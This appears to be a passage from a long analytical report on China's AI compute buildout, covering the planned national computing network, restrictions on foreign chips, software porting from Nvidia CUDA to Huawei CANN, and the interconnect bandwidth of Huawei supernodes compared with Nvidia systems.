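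Poor network lines drop data as well as delaying it. On traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of packets halves the efficiency of a transfer, and losing more than 1% almost stops it, according to Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. Liu gave these figures in an October 2026 article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Liu is arguing for a better network and has an interest in making the old one look bad, but network engineers know well that packet loss slows transfers.

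Network delay gets more attention than it deserves. Beijing set a target of 20 milliseconds between east and west, and many western centres missed it as of 2025. China Mobile's Hubei branch now reports 10 milliseconds from Wuhan to the eight hubs. Delays of this size matter for remote surgery or share trading, but they make little difference to a chatbot that takes seconds to write its answer or a batch of synthetic data that can wait until morning.

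While the job runs, the lab depends on the host site's staff to notice and replace failed chips, and the job must save its progress regularly so it can resume. The lab also has to put its model on the host's machines. The weights of a frontier model are valuable and fit on a few hard drives, and each extra site gives someone another chance to copy them. The ministry's call for proposals includes secure authentication between unrelated owners, which protects the connection but does little against a dishonest administrator. For private labs, the risk of theft may be the strongest reason to keep their best models out of a shared pool. The people running a nationalised effort would worry less about Chinese competitors and more about foreign intelligence services.

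The last issue is payment. In September 2026, a machine with H20 chips rented for 54,500 yuan a month in north China, according to *Index consolidates, with delivery premiums for liquid-cooled data centers and servers*, from the price-reporting firm SMM. In the east a similar machine cost 46,000, or 39,000 under existing annual contracts. The machines had different amounts of memory and the offers had different terms, so even SMM could not compare them directly. An automatic scheduler would have the same trouble. Zhang Huawei says it is still an open question how to share the gains, and even whether the network needs a single scheduling authority. The planning agency says market forces will play the decisive role, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). That suits a marketplace for spare capacity, but it is quite different from the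 scenario in *AI 2027*, in which the state hands the chips to one developer.

### The 2028 plan and the removal of foreign chips

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on linked data centres. The centres would form one network by 2028, and China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the chips. Government bonds and state funds would provide most of the money, and the total excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Upgrades to the electricity grid could bring the total above 5 trillion yuan.

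Bloomberg's sources described the discussions as early, and the government had not confirmed the plan when *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026) appeared the same day. Later documents support the plan's general direction. In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines calling for an integrated national computing network. A November roadmap to 2030 aims for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators and faster links between the hubs and the places with the most demand (*China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus*, 2026). The figures of 2 trillion yuan and an 80% share still come only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

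The 2028 date is in part better supported. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* says Beijing had planned the nationwide network for 2030 and has reportedly brought it forward. But MIIT had already set a goal, in its May 2025 plan, of a fully connected network of public computing by 2028. In that plan, "connected" means that a user can see available capacity in real time and buy it, whoever owns it, so officials could meet the goal without any two centres working on the same model.

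The reported sum averages about $59 billion a year, while the largest American technology companies are spending $725 billion in 2026. Chinese data centres cost less to build, but the shortage of domestic chips and memory would limit the network even with a larger budget.

Beijing's rules on foreign chips affect which chips the pool contains. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that Beijing required data centres in August 2025 to buy at least half their chips from domestic makers, and that by November it had barred foreign accelerators from state-funded projects. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove Nvidia, AMD and Intel parts. Reuters, which reported the guidance in 2025, describes it more narrowly in *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, as a rule that new projects with any state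 money must use only domestic AI chips. Tao's account, like Tom's Hardware's, includes replacing chips at projects already under way.

Because the order applies to unfinished centres, it removes few chips that were already doing useful work and mainly affects new centres. The government can most easily direct the centres it paid for, and those will increasingly hold Ascends and chips from smaller Chinese makers. If it wants Nvidia chips for a national effort, it will have to get them from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which are using them.

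This makes it easier to schedule separate jobs across the network, because fewer centres will hold two incompatible kinds of machine and a scheduler can treat each site as having one kind. But a customer with a CUDA program will find no machines to run it on in the state's part of the network. Domestic chips aren't interchangeable either, because Huawei, Cambricon, Baidu and the others each have their own software.

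The 80% target seems inconsistent with the ban. If state-funded centres may use only domestic chips, a network built mainly with state money should have a domestic share close to 100%. The remaining fifth might be networking equipment and memory, or might leave room for Nvidia chips in centres that already have them. The planners may also not have settled the matter.

### Work that suits a loose pool

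How much such a pool helps depends on how much of a frontier lab's work can be split into separate jobs. The table shows Dean's estimated shares for a leading American company, with the pretraining and post-training rows worked out from the total for training runs. That total falls from 40% in 2026 to 20% at the end of 2027.

| Work | 2026 | Late 2027 | What one job needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 16% | 1% | A very large, tightly linked cluster |
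| Post-training | 24% | 19% | One cluster for updates, scattered machines for rollouts |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 22% | One machine or a small group |
| Research experiments | 6% | 35% | Anything from one machine to thousands of chips |
| AI systems doing research | 4% | 6% | One machine or a small group |
| Serving customers | 28% | 13% | One machine or a small group |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% | One machine |

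The 2027 column is based on the story's assumption that AI systems take over much of the research, so the 2026 column is safer to rely on, though it is also a guess from April 2025.

Synthetic data, serving, AI researchers and monitoring add up to 54% in the 2026 column, excluding rollouts. A lab that did all its work in these proportions on one cluster of 100,000 H100s would have 16,000 of them for pretraining. If a pool took over the 54% and the lab gave every freed chip to pretraining, it would have 70,000, more than four times as many. This is an upper limit, because the pool would need to match 54,000 H100s on work that depends on memory as much as on arithmetic, and the lab would need software for whatever chips it was given.

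Running trained models for customers is the easiest work to send to other sites. If one site fails, the operator can switch its customers to another. This work also has the best record in China. The national cluster at Wuhu has hosted DeepSeek's models since early 2025. A hospital in Hubei sends its scans to an AI diagnostic service over China Mobile's network and gets a first assessment in under ten seconds.

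Memory limits which machines can take part. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB. A server with eight 96 GB H20s has 768 GB, so the model doesn't fit. With eight 141 GB H20s it has 1,128 GB, which leaves only 128 GB for the text of all the conversations in progress. Eight of the first Ascend 910s have 256 GB in total. Operators can compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, or spread the model over several servers if the links between them are fast. Otherwise the older machines can only serve smaller models, which are still useful for work such as routine customer questions and monitoring.

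Generating synthetic data is even less demanding than serving, because no customer is waiting. A site can do the work at night or whenever its own users are less active, and if a machine fails, another can redo its batch. The output is text, which uses very little of these networks' capacity.

Experiments are harder to place. Most are small training runs, and a test of a new training method on 64 chips can run wherever 64 matching chips are free. Larger experiments need chips linked as tightly as in pretraining, though fewer of them. Findings about data or learning rates on Ascends should mostly hold on Nvidia chips, but findings about speed won't, because they depend on the hardware. Researchers, who are already scarce, would also have to spend time maintaining their code for both platforms.

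### Sending weights out and bringing rollouts back

Rollouts fall between serving and training, because the scattered copies of the model need new weights from time to time. Take the trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, and a line of 100 gigabits per second to a distant site:

10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 8 × 10^12 bits

8 × 10^12 bits / 10^11 bits per second = 80 seconds

On the one-gigabit line that Hanso priced, the same transfer takes over two hours. With packet loss above Liu's 0.5% threshold, the 80-second transfer takes at least 160 seconds.

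If the training cluster produced new weights every 20 minutes, the 80-second transfers would keep the line busy about 7% of the time. The distant chips can keep working with the old weights until the new ones arrive, so some rollouts would come from a slightly out-of-date model. Sending back ten thousand rollouts of 20,000 tokens each would take about an eighth of a second, since they come to 1.6 gigabytes at eight bytes per token, which covers the token and its probability.

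The cost of the line is a bigger concern. At the single-gigabit price, 100 gigabits would cost 16 million yuan a month for one site, though no carrier would charge the full rate for that much capacity. China Mobile and China Telecom own much of the fibre and would run most of the planned centres, so a state project might get the capacity at close to cost. With twenty rollout sites, the training cluster would need twenty such lines, or a system in which each site passes the weights on to the next.

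Generating rollouts on one kind of chip and training on another can also make training unstable. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the update depends on the probability the model assigned to each token when it generated the rollout. Ascend and Nvidia chips round numbers slightly differently and use different software, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities, and these differences can add up over thousands of tokens. The usual remedy is for the training cluster to recompute the probabilities itself, which takes some extra computation but no extra coordination.

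In 2025, Prime Intellect, an American start-up, publicly tested reinforcement learning on scattered machines. Contributors around the world generated rollouts on their own GPUs, and a central cluster used them to update INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. The experiment showed that this arrangement works over ordinary internet connections. At two bytes per weight, each new version of the model was about 64 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the transfer in the example above. The company started from an existing Alibaba model and improved it only slightly, so the experiment is better evidence that the logistics work than that the method produces good models.

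### DeepSeek's order as a division of labour

The Chinese lab DeepSeek already plans to divide its work by type of chip, without a national scheduler. It has a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia and intends to equip it with 160,000 or more of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The chips are for serving users, and DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. It tried training on Huawei hardware earlier but went back to Nvidia.

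Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output gives a rough idea of the order's size. It puts this year's 1.5 million Ascends at 880,000 H100-equivalents. The 430,000 910Cs account for about 330,000 of that, at their published speed. The other 1.07 million chips, all from the 950 series, share the remaining 550,000, or about half an H100 each:

160,000 × 0.51 ≈ 82,000 H100-equivalents

This assumes that the two 950 models have the same arithmetic speed. The result is almost exactly the size that Huawei's whole Horinger campus was in August. It equals half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so delivery will probably run well into 2027. TechNode notes that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can produce.

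Serving customers on Ascends appeals to DeepSeek because it frees Nvidia capacity for training. H100-equivalents are a poor guide to how much capacity it frees, because serving speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The arrangement also avoids most of the steps that are difficult for the national network. One company owns the machines, which are all the same model and will run one kind of work, so it doesn't have to trust outsiders or settle bills with them. A public network is more useful to a lab that can't afford 160,000 chips of its own, such as Moonshot or Z.ai.

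Huawei designed the 950DT, unlike the 950PR, for training as well as for generating answers. But DeepSeek wants it only for generating answers, which suggests that the obstacle to training on it is more the software and the effort of keeping a long run going than the chip's speed.

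## Software barriers between Nvidia, Huawei and other chips

Researchers write AI models in Python, and most of that code would work on any accelerator. But each chipmaker builds the software underneath for its own hardware. A training program made for Nvidia chips needs new versions of several of these lower layers before it can run on a Huawei Ascend, and it usually needs much more work before it runs fast.

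### From the model code down to the chip

Suppose one line of a model's code multiplies a layer's input by a matrix of weights, using PyTorch, the open-source library that most AI developers use. A training framework on top of PyTorch decides which chips hold which pieces of the matrix and when they exchange results. The best known is Nvidia's Megatron. To do the multiplication, PyTorch calls an operator, a routine for one mathematical operation, from a library made for the chip being used. If several chips hold pieces of the matrix, a communication library adds up their partial results. Below these libraries, a runtime allocates memory and queues the work, and a driver hands it to the chip.

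CUDA is Nvidia's platform for the software layers below PyTorch, and CANN is Huawei's. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Huawei's paper on training a model for images and text, lists the counterparts. Huawei's aclNN replaces Nvidia's operator library cuDNN, HCCL replaces the communication library NCCL, and Huawei has its own runtime, driver and programming language. Smaller chipmakers have built their own versions of these layers for their hardware.

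| Layer | Nvidia (CUDA) | Huawei (CANN) | Cambricon (Neuware) | Moore Threads (MUSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to PyTorch | built in | torch_npu | torch_mlu | torch_musa |
| Operator library | cuDNN | aclNN | CNNL | muDNN |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL | CNCL | MCCL |
| Language for new operators | CUDA C | Ascend C | BANG C | MUSA C |

Moore Threads made MUSA closely resemble Nvidia's CUDA and supplies a tool that converts CUDA source code. Huawei's chips differ more from Nvidia's. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes the Ascend core as a matrix unit, a vector unit for element-by-element work and an engine that moves data between memories. An Nvidia GPU instead runs thousands of small threads, so a routine hand-tuned for one design is poorly suited to the other.

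Frameworks are a second barrier, higher in the software stack. Megatron uses PyTorch but also calls Nvidia's libraries directly, and Chen and colleagues write that neither Megatron nor common tools for speeding up the attention step, such as FlashAttention, can run on Ascend without changes. Huawei therefore built its own version of Megatron, MindSpeed. It also has a full alternative to PyTorch, MindSpore, and models written for MindSpore must be ported before they can run on Nvidia chips.

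### Missing and slow operators

In the simplest port, a developer installs torch_npu, which maps PyTorch's operators onto CANN's, and changes the name of the device in the code. Code that runs through PyTorch should then work if CANN has the operators it needs. The developer must rewrite any code that bypasses PyTorch, which in a large training run tends to be the code that matters most for speed.

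Chen and colleagues replaced the standard fast-attention routine with Huawei's own. They also found that convolution, an operation common in image models, ran slowly in version 8.0 of CANN, so they swapped it for an equivalent matrix multiplication. They then had to extend their conversion tool so that saved models still loaded. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that interprets and generates images, likewise used a different set of combined routines on each platform for attention and the expert layers.

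Huawei's CANN software still lacks many rarely used operators, according to Chen and colleagues. A missing operator is easy to notice because the program stops, but a slow one leaves the program running at a fraction of the chip's speed, and finding it takes engineers who know the hardware.

Yu's study gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong, although it covers running models rather than training them. Yu set up two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a single machine with 16 Ascend chips, using vLLM-Ascend, a version of a popular program for serving models. The software needed twelve patches before it started up and gave correct answers. Many of the faults came from untested combinations of features, such as image input with a model split into pipeline stages. One fault corrupted the model's output without raising an error. Under heavy load, the chips also occasionally had low-level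 memory errors, each of which crashed the process.

With the patches, the ported image model scored 48.0% on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of reasoning about pictures, matching or beating the reference version. But Yu had to switch off several features that speed up serving, and the study covers only one machine and one family of models.

### Small numerical differences

The rounding differences that can disrupt reinforcement learning on mixed chips also appear in pretraining. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, can't represent any number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Real chips keep their running totals at higher precision, which makes the errors far smaller, but chipmakers order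 the additions differently, so the results still don't match exactly.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested how much this affects training. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on the same data with an Nvidia A100 and with each of four other chip types, which they call A, B, C and D and don't name. At every step they compared the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are:

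mean relative error = average over 300 steps of |loss on A100 − loss on other chip| / loss on A100

The results were 0.391%, 0.477%, 0.584% and 1.215%. All four are below 1.5%, the pass mark that the laboratory had set itself.

Three hundred steps are enough to catch a badly wrong operator, because loss falls fastest at the start of training and a large gradient error soon makes it stall or shoot up, but they are far too few to show that a full run would succeed. Tang and colleagues note that pretraining a large model often takes millions of steps, so the test covers at most 0.03% of such a run. A fault that appears once in 10,000 steps would probably not have occurred. Loss is also high at the start, so a given gap is smaller in percentage terms. A difference of 0.1 is 1% of a loss of 10 but 5% of a loss of 2. Two runs on the same A100s can also differ a little, so a second A100 run would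 have been a useful baseline, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

If a model's loss stayed 1.2% too high to the end of training, the developer would need about a quarter more compute to close the gap, because loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of compute in the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020. The test measures only the size of the difference, not its direction, so the worst chip's loss may equally have been slightly lower than the A100's at times.

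Longer runs are more reassuring. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same data with their Ascend framework and with Llama-Factory, a framework from the Nvidia ecosystem, and the final benchmark scores differed by at most 1.5 points. The *Intern Lumina U2* team trained the same design on 1,024 Ascend 910Bs and on Nvidia GPUs. The Ascend model did better on eight of ten tests of image understanding, and the two tied on GenEval, a test of image generation. The Ascend run had more chips and a larger token budget, so the scores can't show which hardware is better, but they do show that a training recipe can work on both.

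Numerical differences also cause a problem in a mixed cluster because data parallelism needs every copy of the model to have identical weights. If Ascend and Nvidia chips apply the same averaged gradient but round it differently, the copies slowly diverge. Engineers can fix this by computing the update in one place or by regularly copying the weights from one group of chips to the other, which adds some communication.

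### Communication libraries that cannot talk to each other

The communication library is among the easier parts to change when porting a program from one kind of chip to another. PyTorch has a common interface for collective operations, so the developer selects Huawei's HCCL instead of Nvidia's NCCL. The Ascend chips then exchange data with each other.

A mixed cluster needs an all-reduce that includes both kinds of chip. Neither NCCL nor HCCL can do this, because NCCL cannot address an Ascend's memory and HCCL cannot address a GPU's. Tang and colleagues add that servers from different makers have different numbers of network cards and different internal wiring, which makes a single efficient library hard to write. They built DiComm, a library that moves data between unlike chips either through the servers' main memory or directly over the network. Incompatible libraries are therefore an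 obstacle only when one job runs on mixed chips.

### Models trained only on domestic chips

Huawei has shown that large models can be trained without Nvidia chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the company trained a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, and reports performance comparable to DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

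The team chose the model to suit the chip. They built a simulator of the Ascend system, used it to test about 10,000 possible designs and kept the fastest overall. Ascends have a lot of arithmetic power relative to their memory and network bandwidth, so the best designs had wide layers, which keep the matrix unit busy. When the real run began, a full step took 17.2 seconds, compared with 15.5 in the simulation.

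Most of the remaining gains came from tuning. An early version on 4,000 chips reached 18.9% utilisation, and the final version reached 30.0% after the team rearranged the traffic between chips, recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them and moved experts between chips to even out the load. If the chips were 910Bs, at 0.4 petaflops each, 100 days of training at the final rate would come to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1/160 of the reference run.

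*AsyncHZP* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance's research team, gives utilisation figures for another non-GPU accelerator. It doesn't name the chip, but the chip's 64 GB of memory and speed of more than 300 teraflops would fit the Ascend 910B.

| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion weights, early version | about 4,000 | 18.9% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, final version | about 6,000 | 30.0% |
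| ByteDance, 36 billion weights, no experts | 256 | 46.3% |
| ByteDance, same model | 1,024 | 42.2% |
| ByteDance, 100 billion weights, with experts | 384 | 27.1% |

Mixture-of-experts models, the design most frontier models now use, reached 27% to 30% utilization, so the 40% assumed for the reference run looks too high for them. At 30%, the run would need about 513,000 Ascend 910Cs for 100 days, compared with 385,000 at 40%. These models also lose some efficiency on Nvidia chips, so the software gap explains only part of the shortfall.

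The largest domestic training run with a detailed public account is by China Telecom, one of the three state carriers. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes pretraining a model with 285 billion weights in MindSpore on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, roughly 6,300 H100-equivalents. The engineers again shaped the model to fit the chip. They chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10%, and gained another 16% by avoiding pipeline parallelism.

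One of their smaller fixes helped more as the cluster grew. Each server has ordinary processors that hand work to the accelerators. If a background task delays one of these processors, its accelerator starts late and the others wait. The engineers reserved certain processor cores for training and moved other tasks elsewhere. This raised speed by 1% to 2% on 512 accelerators and by 5% to 10% on 8,192. The reference run would need a cluster about 60 times larger, and nobody has published evidence on how Ascend software behaves at that size. Meituan's claimed run on 50,000 domestic accelerators would come closest.

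Other cases involve less than a full pretraining run, or come with little detail:

- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascends, according to Graylin and colleagues.
- Chen and colleagues trained a 671-billion-weight model for images and text on Ascends, but they started from DeepSeek's existing language model.
- A Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs and adjusted all of its weights, according to the Shenzhen government, whose claim James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, adds that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training, though they have done well at inference.

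### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek, by contrast, reportedly struggled to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. After it released R1, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Ascends instead of Nvidia chips, according to three people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of "persistent technical issues" while DeepSeek was training its next model, R2. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on the Ascends, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The company went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference. R2 had been due in May 2025, but its launch was delayed.

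SiliconANGLE (2025) lists unstable chips, slower links between chips and weaker software as causes, but doesn't say which of them stopped DeepSeek. Accounts of the episode go back to the same few anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Later behaviour supports them, though. DeepSeek's large Ascend order is for serving users, and in September 2026 China's frontier labs still trained largely on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

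Huawei could do in 2025 what DeepSeek could not because its own engineers wrote the lower layers of the software and could change them. They also designed the model around the chip, while DeepSeek presumably wanted to train a design of its own choosing. Huawei needed only a working demonstration, whereas DeepSeek needed a better model than R1 by a certain date. China Telecom is a state company with strong reasons to use domestic hardware, so its choice of Ascend is weak evidence of what a buyer free to choose would prefer.

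The runs by Huawei and China Telecom show that Ascends can train a large model. DeepSeek's attempt suggests that switching can delay a good lab by several months, and private labs have so far been unwilling to accept that delay.

### One-time cost or recurring cost

Some of the work has to be done only once. Huawei has already written HCCL, MindSpeed and the operators for standard models, so later developers don't need to. In September 2026 it also published the pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning code for its openPangu-2.0 model (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). A lab can now start from a complete training program for Ascend, which DeepSeek could not do in early 2025.

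Other software work has to be repeated for each new model design, as with Yu's patches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses sparse attention, in which the model relates each token to only a selected few earlier ones. Yu found that Ascend's support was least mature for this and the model's other newer parts. DeepSeek had introduced the method in 2025, and in July 2026 the Ascend serving software still broke on it in some settings. By November, China Telecom had built sparse attention into its 285-billion-weight model and written several special routines to train it efficiently. A lab that uses Ascends can therefore get new methods working, but it may have to wait months longer than its rivals or have its own engineers do the work sooner.

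New chips also bring back the work of adapting software. Huawei's 950 series changes the basic design by adding GPU-like threads to the older vector style of processing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* suggests that the need for major software redesign may be one reason adoption looks slow. The change should eventually make CUDA programs easier to convert, because they also use threads. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027.

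Paul Triolo, writing in the report by Graylin and colleagues, expects Moonshot to keep its flagship pretraining on Nvidia as long as it can get the chips, partly because its researchers get more done with CUDA. He expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Huawei's Ascend chips first. Large pretraining runs would follow only when the Ascend 950 has shown steady utilisation and reliability, or when Nvidia chips become too hard to get. That seems right, and it means the best private teams will have little practice with large Ascend runs if the state ever asks them to do one.

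The software barrier is the extra work that each new model design and each new chip requires, and Huawei's growing stock of finished software is gradually reducing it. *AI 2027* allows a month or two for solving the software problems. That is plausible for getting a program to run and give correct answers on a second kind of chip, but optimistic for a stable run on hundreds of thousands of chips, given that Huawei's engineers could not fix DeepSeek's run before its planned launch.

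### How far common layers have closed the gap

Developers have three kinds of shared software that could spare them from writing everything twice.

PyTorch has done the most to lower these barriers. It lets a chipmaker plug in its own back end, such as torch_npu, and keep the same model code above it. Tang and colleagues defined DIOPI, a standard specification for operators that sits between PyTorch and the chipmakers' libraries. It covers more than 300 of PyTorch's roughly 1,200 operators. With their DiTorch package, a user adds one line to a program and the same code runs on any supported chip, but somebody still has to write and tune each operator for each chip.

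Huawei promised in September 2025 to publish the source code of most of CANN by the end of that year and to open the interfaces of its compiler. Open code lets outsiders fix faults themselves. Yu could write the twelve patches because the serving software's source was available. The memory errors were deep in the chip's own routines, and Yu could only work around them with a monitor that restarted the process after each crash. It is unclear how much published code will help with such faults, since fixing them takes detailed knowledge of the hardware.

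Open compilers have achieved less so far. Compilers like the one behind Triton, an open-source language developed by OpenAI, can generate fast routines from one description of an operation, so nobody has to write each by hand. Such compilers would do most to reduce the recurring work. But Yu found none in the Ascend serving software in July 2026. The software used routines from Huawei's library or code compiled in advance, and operations they didn't cover ran in a slower mode.

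A national effort could limit the tuning work by supporting only a few kinds of chip. Nvidia and Ascend hardware together make up most of China's stock in H100-equivalents, and keeping a frontier model running well on both takes roughly twice as much tuning as on one. Adding the nine smaller Chinese makers would mean tuning for up to nine more platforms, and their chips combined would provide less compute than a single reference run needs.

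## Connections between chips, inside and between machines

Even if a training program runs well on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, the chips still have to exchange data during every step. The fastest links only connect chips of the same make, so chips from different makers have to use the ordinary network between servers. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that network carries about a ninth as much data per second as the links inside a rack.

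### Three levels of connection

The first level of connection is inside the package, the sealed unit that people usually call a chip. There the processor reads and writes its high-bandwidth memory at 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) in a Blackwell and 3.2 TB/s in a Huawei Ascend 910C.

The second level joins chips within a server or supernode. Nvidia uses NVLink and Huawei uses UnifiedBus (Lingqu in Chinese), both of which let one chip use another's memory directly. Each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, can send 0.9 TB/s to the others, while a 910C in a Huawei supernode can send 0.4 TB/s.

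The third level joins servers or supernodes to each other. Operators use either InfiniBand, a network standard from supercomputing, or Ethernet, the standard in most data centres. Both support RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's main processor. RDMA over Ethernet is called RoCE. Epoch AI puts bandwidth at this level at 0.1 TB/s per chip for Blackwell, so bandwidth falls about ninefold at each step outward.

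| Connection | One-way bandwidth per chip | Training work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | 8 TB/s (Blackwell), 3.2 TB/s (910C) | All arithmetic |
| Chips within a supernode | 0.9 TB/s (Blackwell), 0.4 TB/s (910C) | Tensor parallelism, traffic between experts |
| Servers or supernodes | 0.1 TB/s (Blackwell) | Pipeline and data parallelism |

Chipmakers usually advertise link speeds with sending and receiving added together, which doubles the number. For example, Nvidia advertises 1.8 TB/s for Blackwell's NVLink, which is 0.9 TB/s each way. Per-chip link speeds here are one-way unless stated otherwise.

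### Huawei's supernodes

Huawei's strategy is to make up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its first large supernode, CloudMatrix 384, came out in 2025 and joins 384 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and CloudMatrix is the cloud service built on it. Liao's *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet* describes 12 racks of 32 chips each and four racks of network equipment. The system has 18 optical modules per chip, 6,912 in all, to turn electrical signals into light and back. The network is non-blocking, so all the chips can send at their full 0.4 TB/s at once, whichever chips they are sending to.

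The whole system performs about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 for a Blackwell NVL72, and has 49 TB of high-bandwidth memory against 14 TB. But it draws 559 kilowatts against 145, so each petaflop takes more than twice as much power.

Customers had more than 1,000 of these 910C supernodes by September 2026, according to Huawei figures in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, 1,000 supernodes contain 384,000 chips, almost exactly the number of 910Cs that the reference run needs at 40% utilisation. But they belong to internet companies, telecom carriers, banks, hospitals and others, so in practice they are about a thousand separate machines.

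Huawei's next design is much larger. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's chairmen, announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. It would fill 160 cabinets, 32 of them just for communication, and cover 1,000 square metres. Copper cables can join two cabinets at most, so Huawei uses optical links throughout. It says that it has made these links 100 times more reliable and that a signal takes 2.1 microseconds to pass between chips in different cabinets.

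Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't make a network of this size non-blocking, so neighbouring chips have the best connections and traffic between distant ones may have to queue on shared links. The advertised bandwidth is the rate at which each chip can put data into the network, which doesn't guarantee that a chip 100 racks away can receive data at that rate. Huawei has not published the figures that would show how fast distant chips can exchange data, such as how much can flow between the two halves of the machine at once.

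It's unclear whether anyone has a full Atlas 950 yet. Global Times reported in September that Huawei says the system is in large-scale commercial use. But Xinhua, covering the same event, gave the previous generation's maximum as 1,024 chips, which is one pod, so the installed systems are probably single pods or smaller. The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

Huawei also announced a cluster of 64 Atlas 950s, again for late 2026. Its 524 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision would equal about 265,000 H100s, nearly enough for the reference run. But it would need 524,288 chips, far more than Huawei's expected output of 950DTs this year.

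In September 2026 Huawei presented the Atlas 960E, a supernode for its next chip, the Ascend 960. The supernode connects up to 4,096 chips and delivers 8 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, matching the full Atlas 950 with half as many chips. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China* distinguishes it from the Atlas 960 on Huawei's roadmap, which would have 15,488 chips.

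The main new feature is near-packaged optics. Conventional systems send electrical signals over copper to an optical module at the edge of the server. The new system converts the signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip, which reduces power use and avoids copper's limits on distance and speed. Huawei says about 5,500 of its new optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. These are design figures, because the first Ascend 960s are not due until early 2027.

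### Bandwidth per chip compared with Nvidia

The table uses Epoch AI's one-way figures.

| System | Expected or actual date | Chips | One-way bandwidth per chip | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 2025 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Huawei paper, and SemiAnalysis |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | Shipping | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Nvidia, halved |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | Late 2026 | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | Huawei, halved |
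| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | Late 2026 | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Nvidia, halved |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | Late 2027 | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | Calculated from Huawei's total |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 2028 | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | Nvidia roadmap |

On paper, Huawei's chips had 44% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's in 2025 and have 56% in the late-2026 generation. None of these figures is an independent measurement of a working system. The real gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's figure applies between any two chips in the rack, while Huawei's applies only at the chip's own port.

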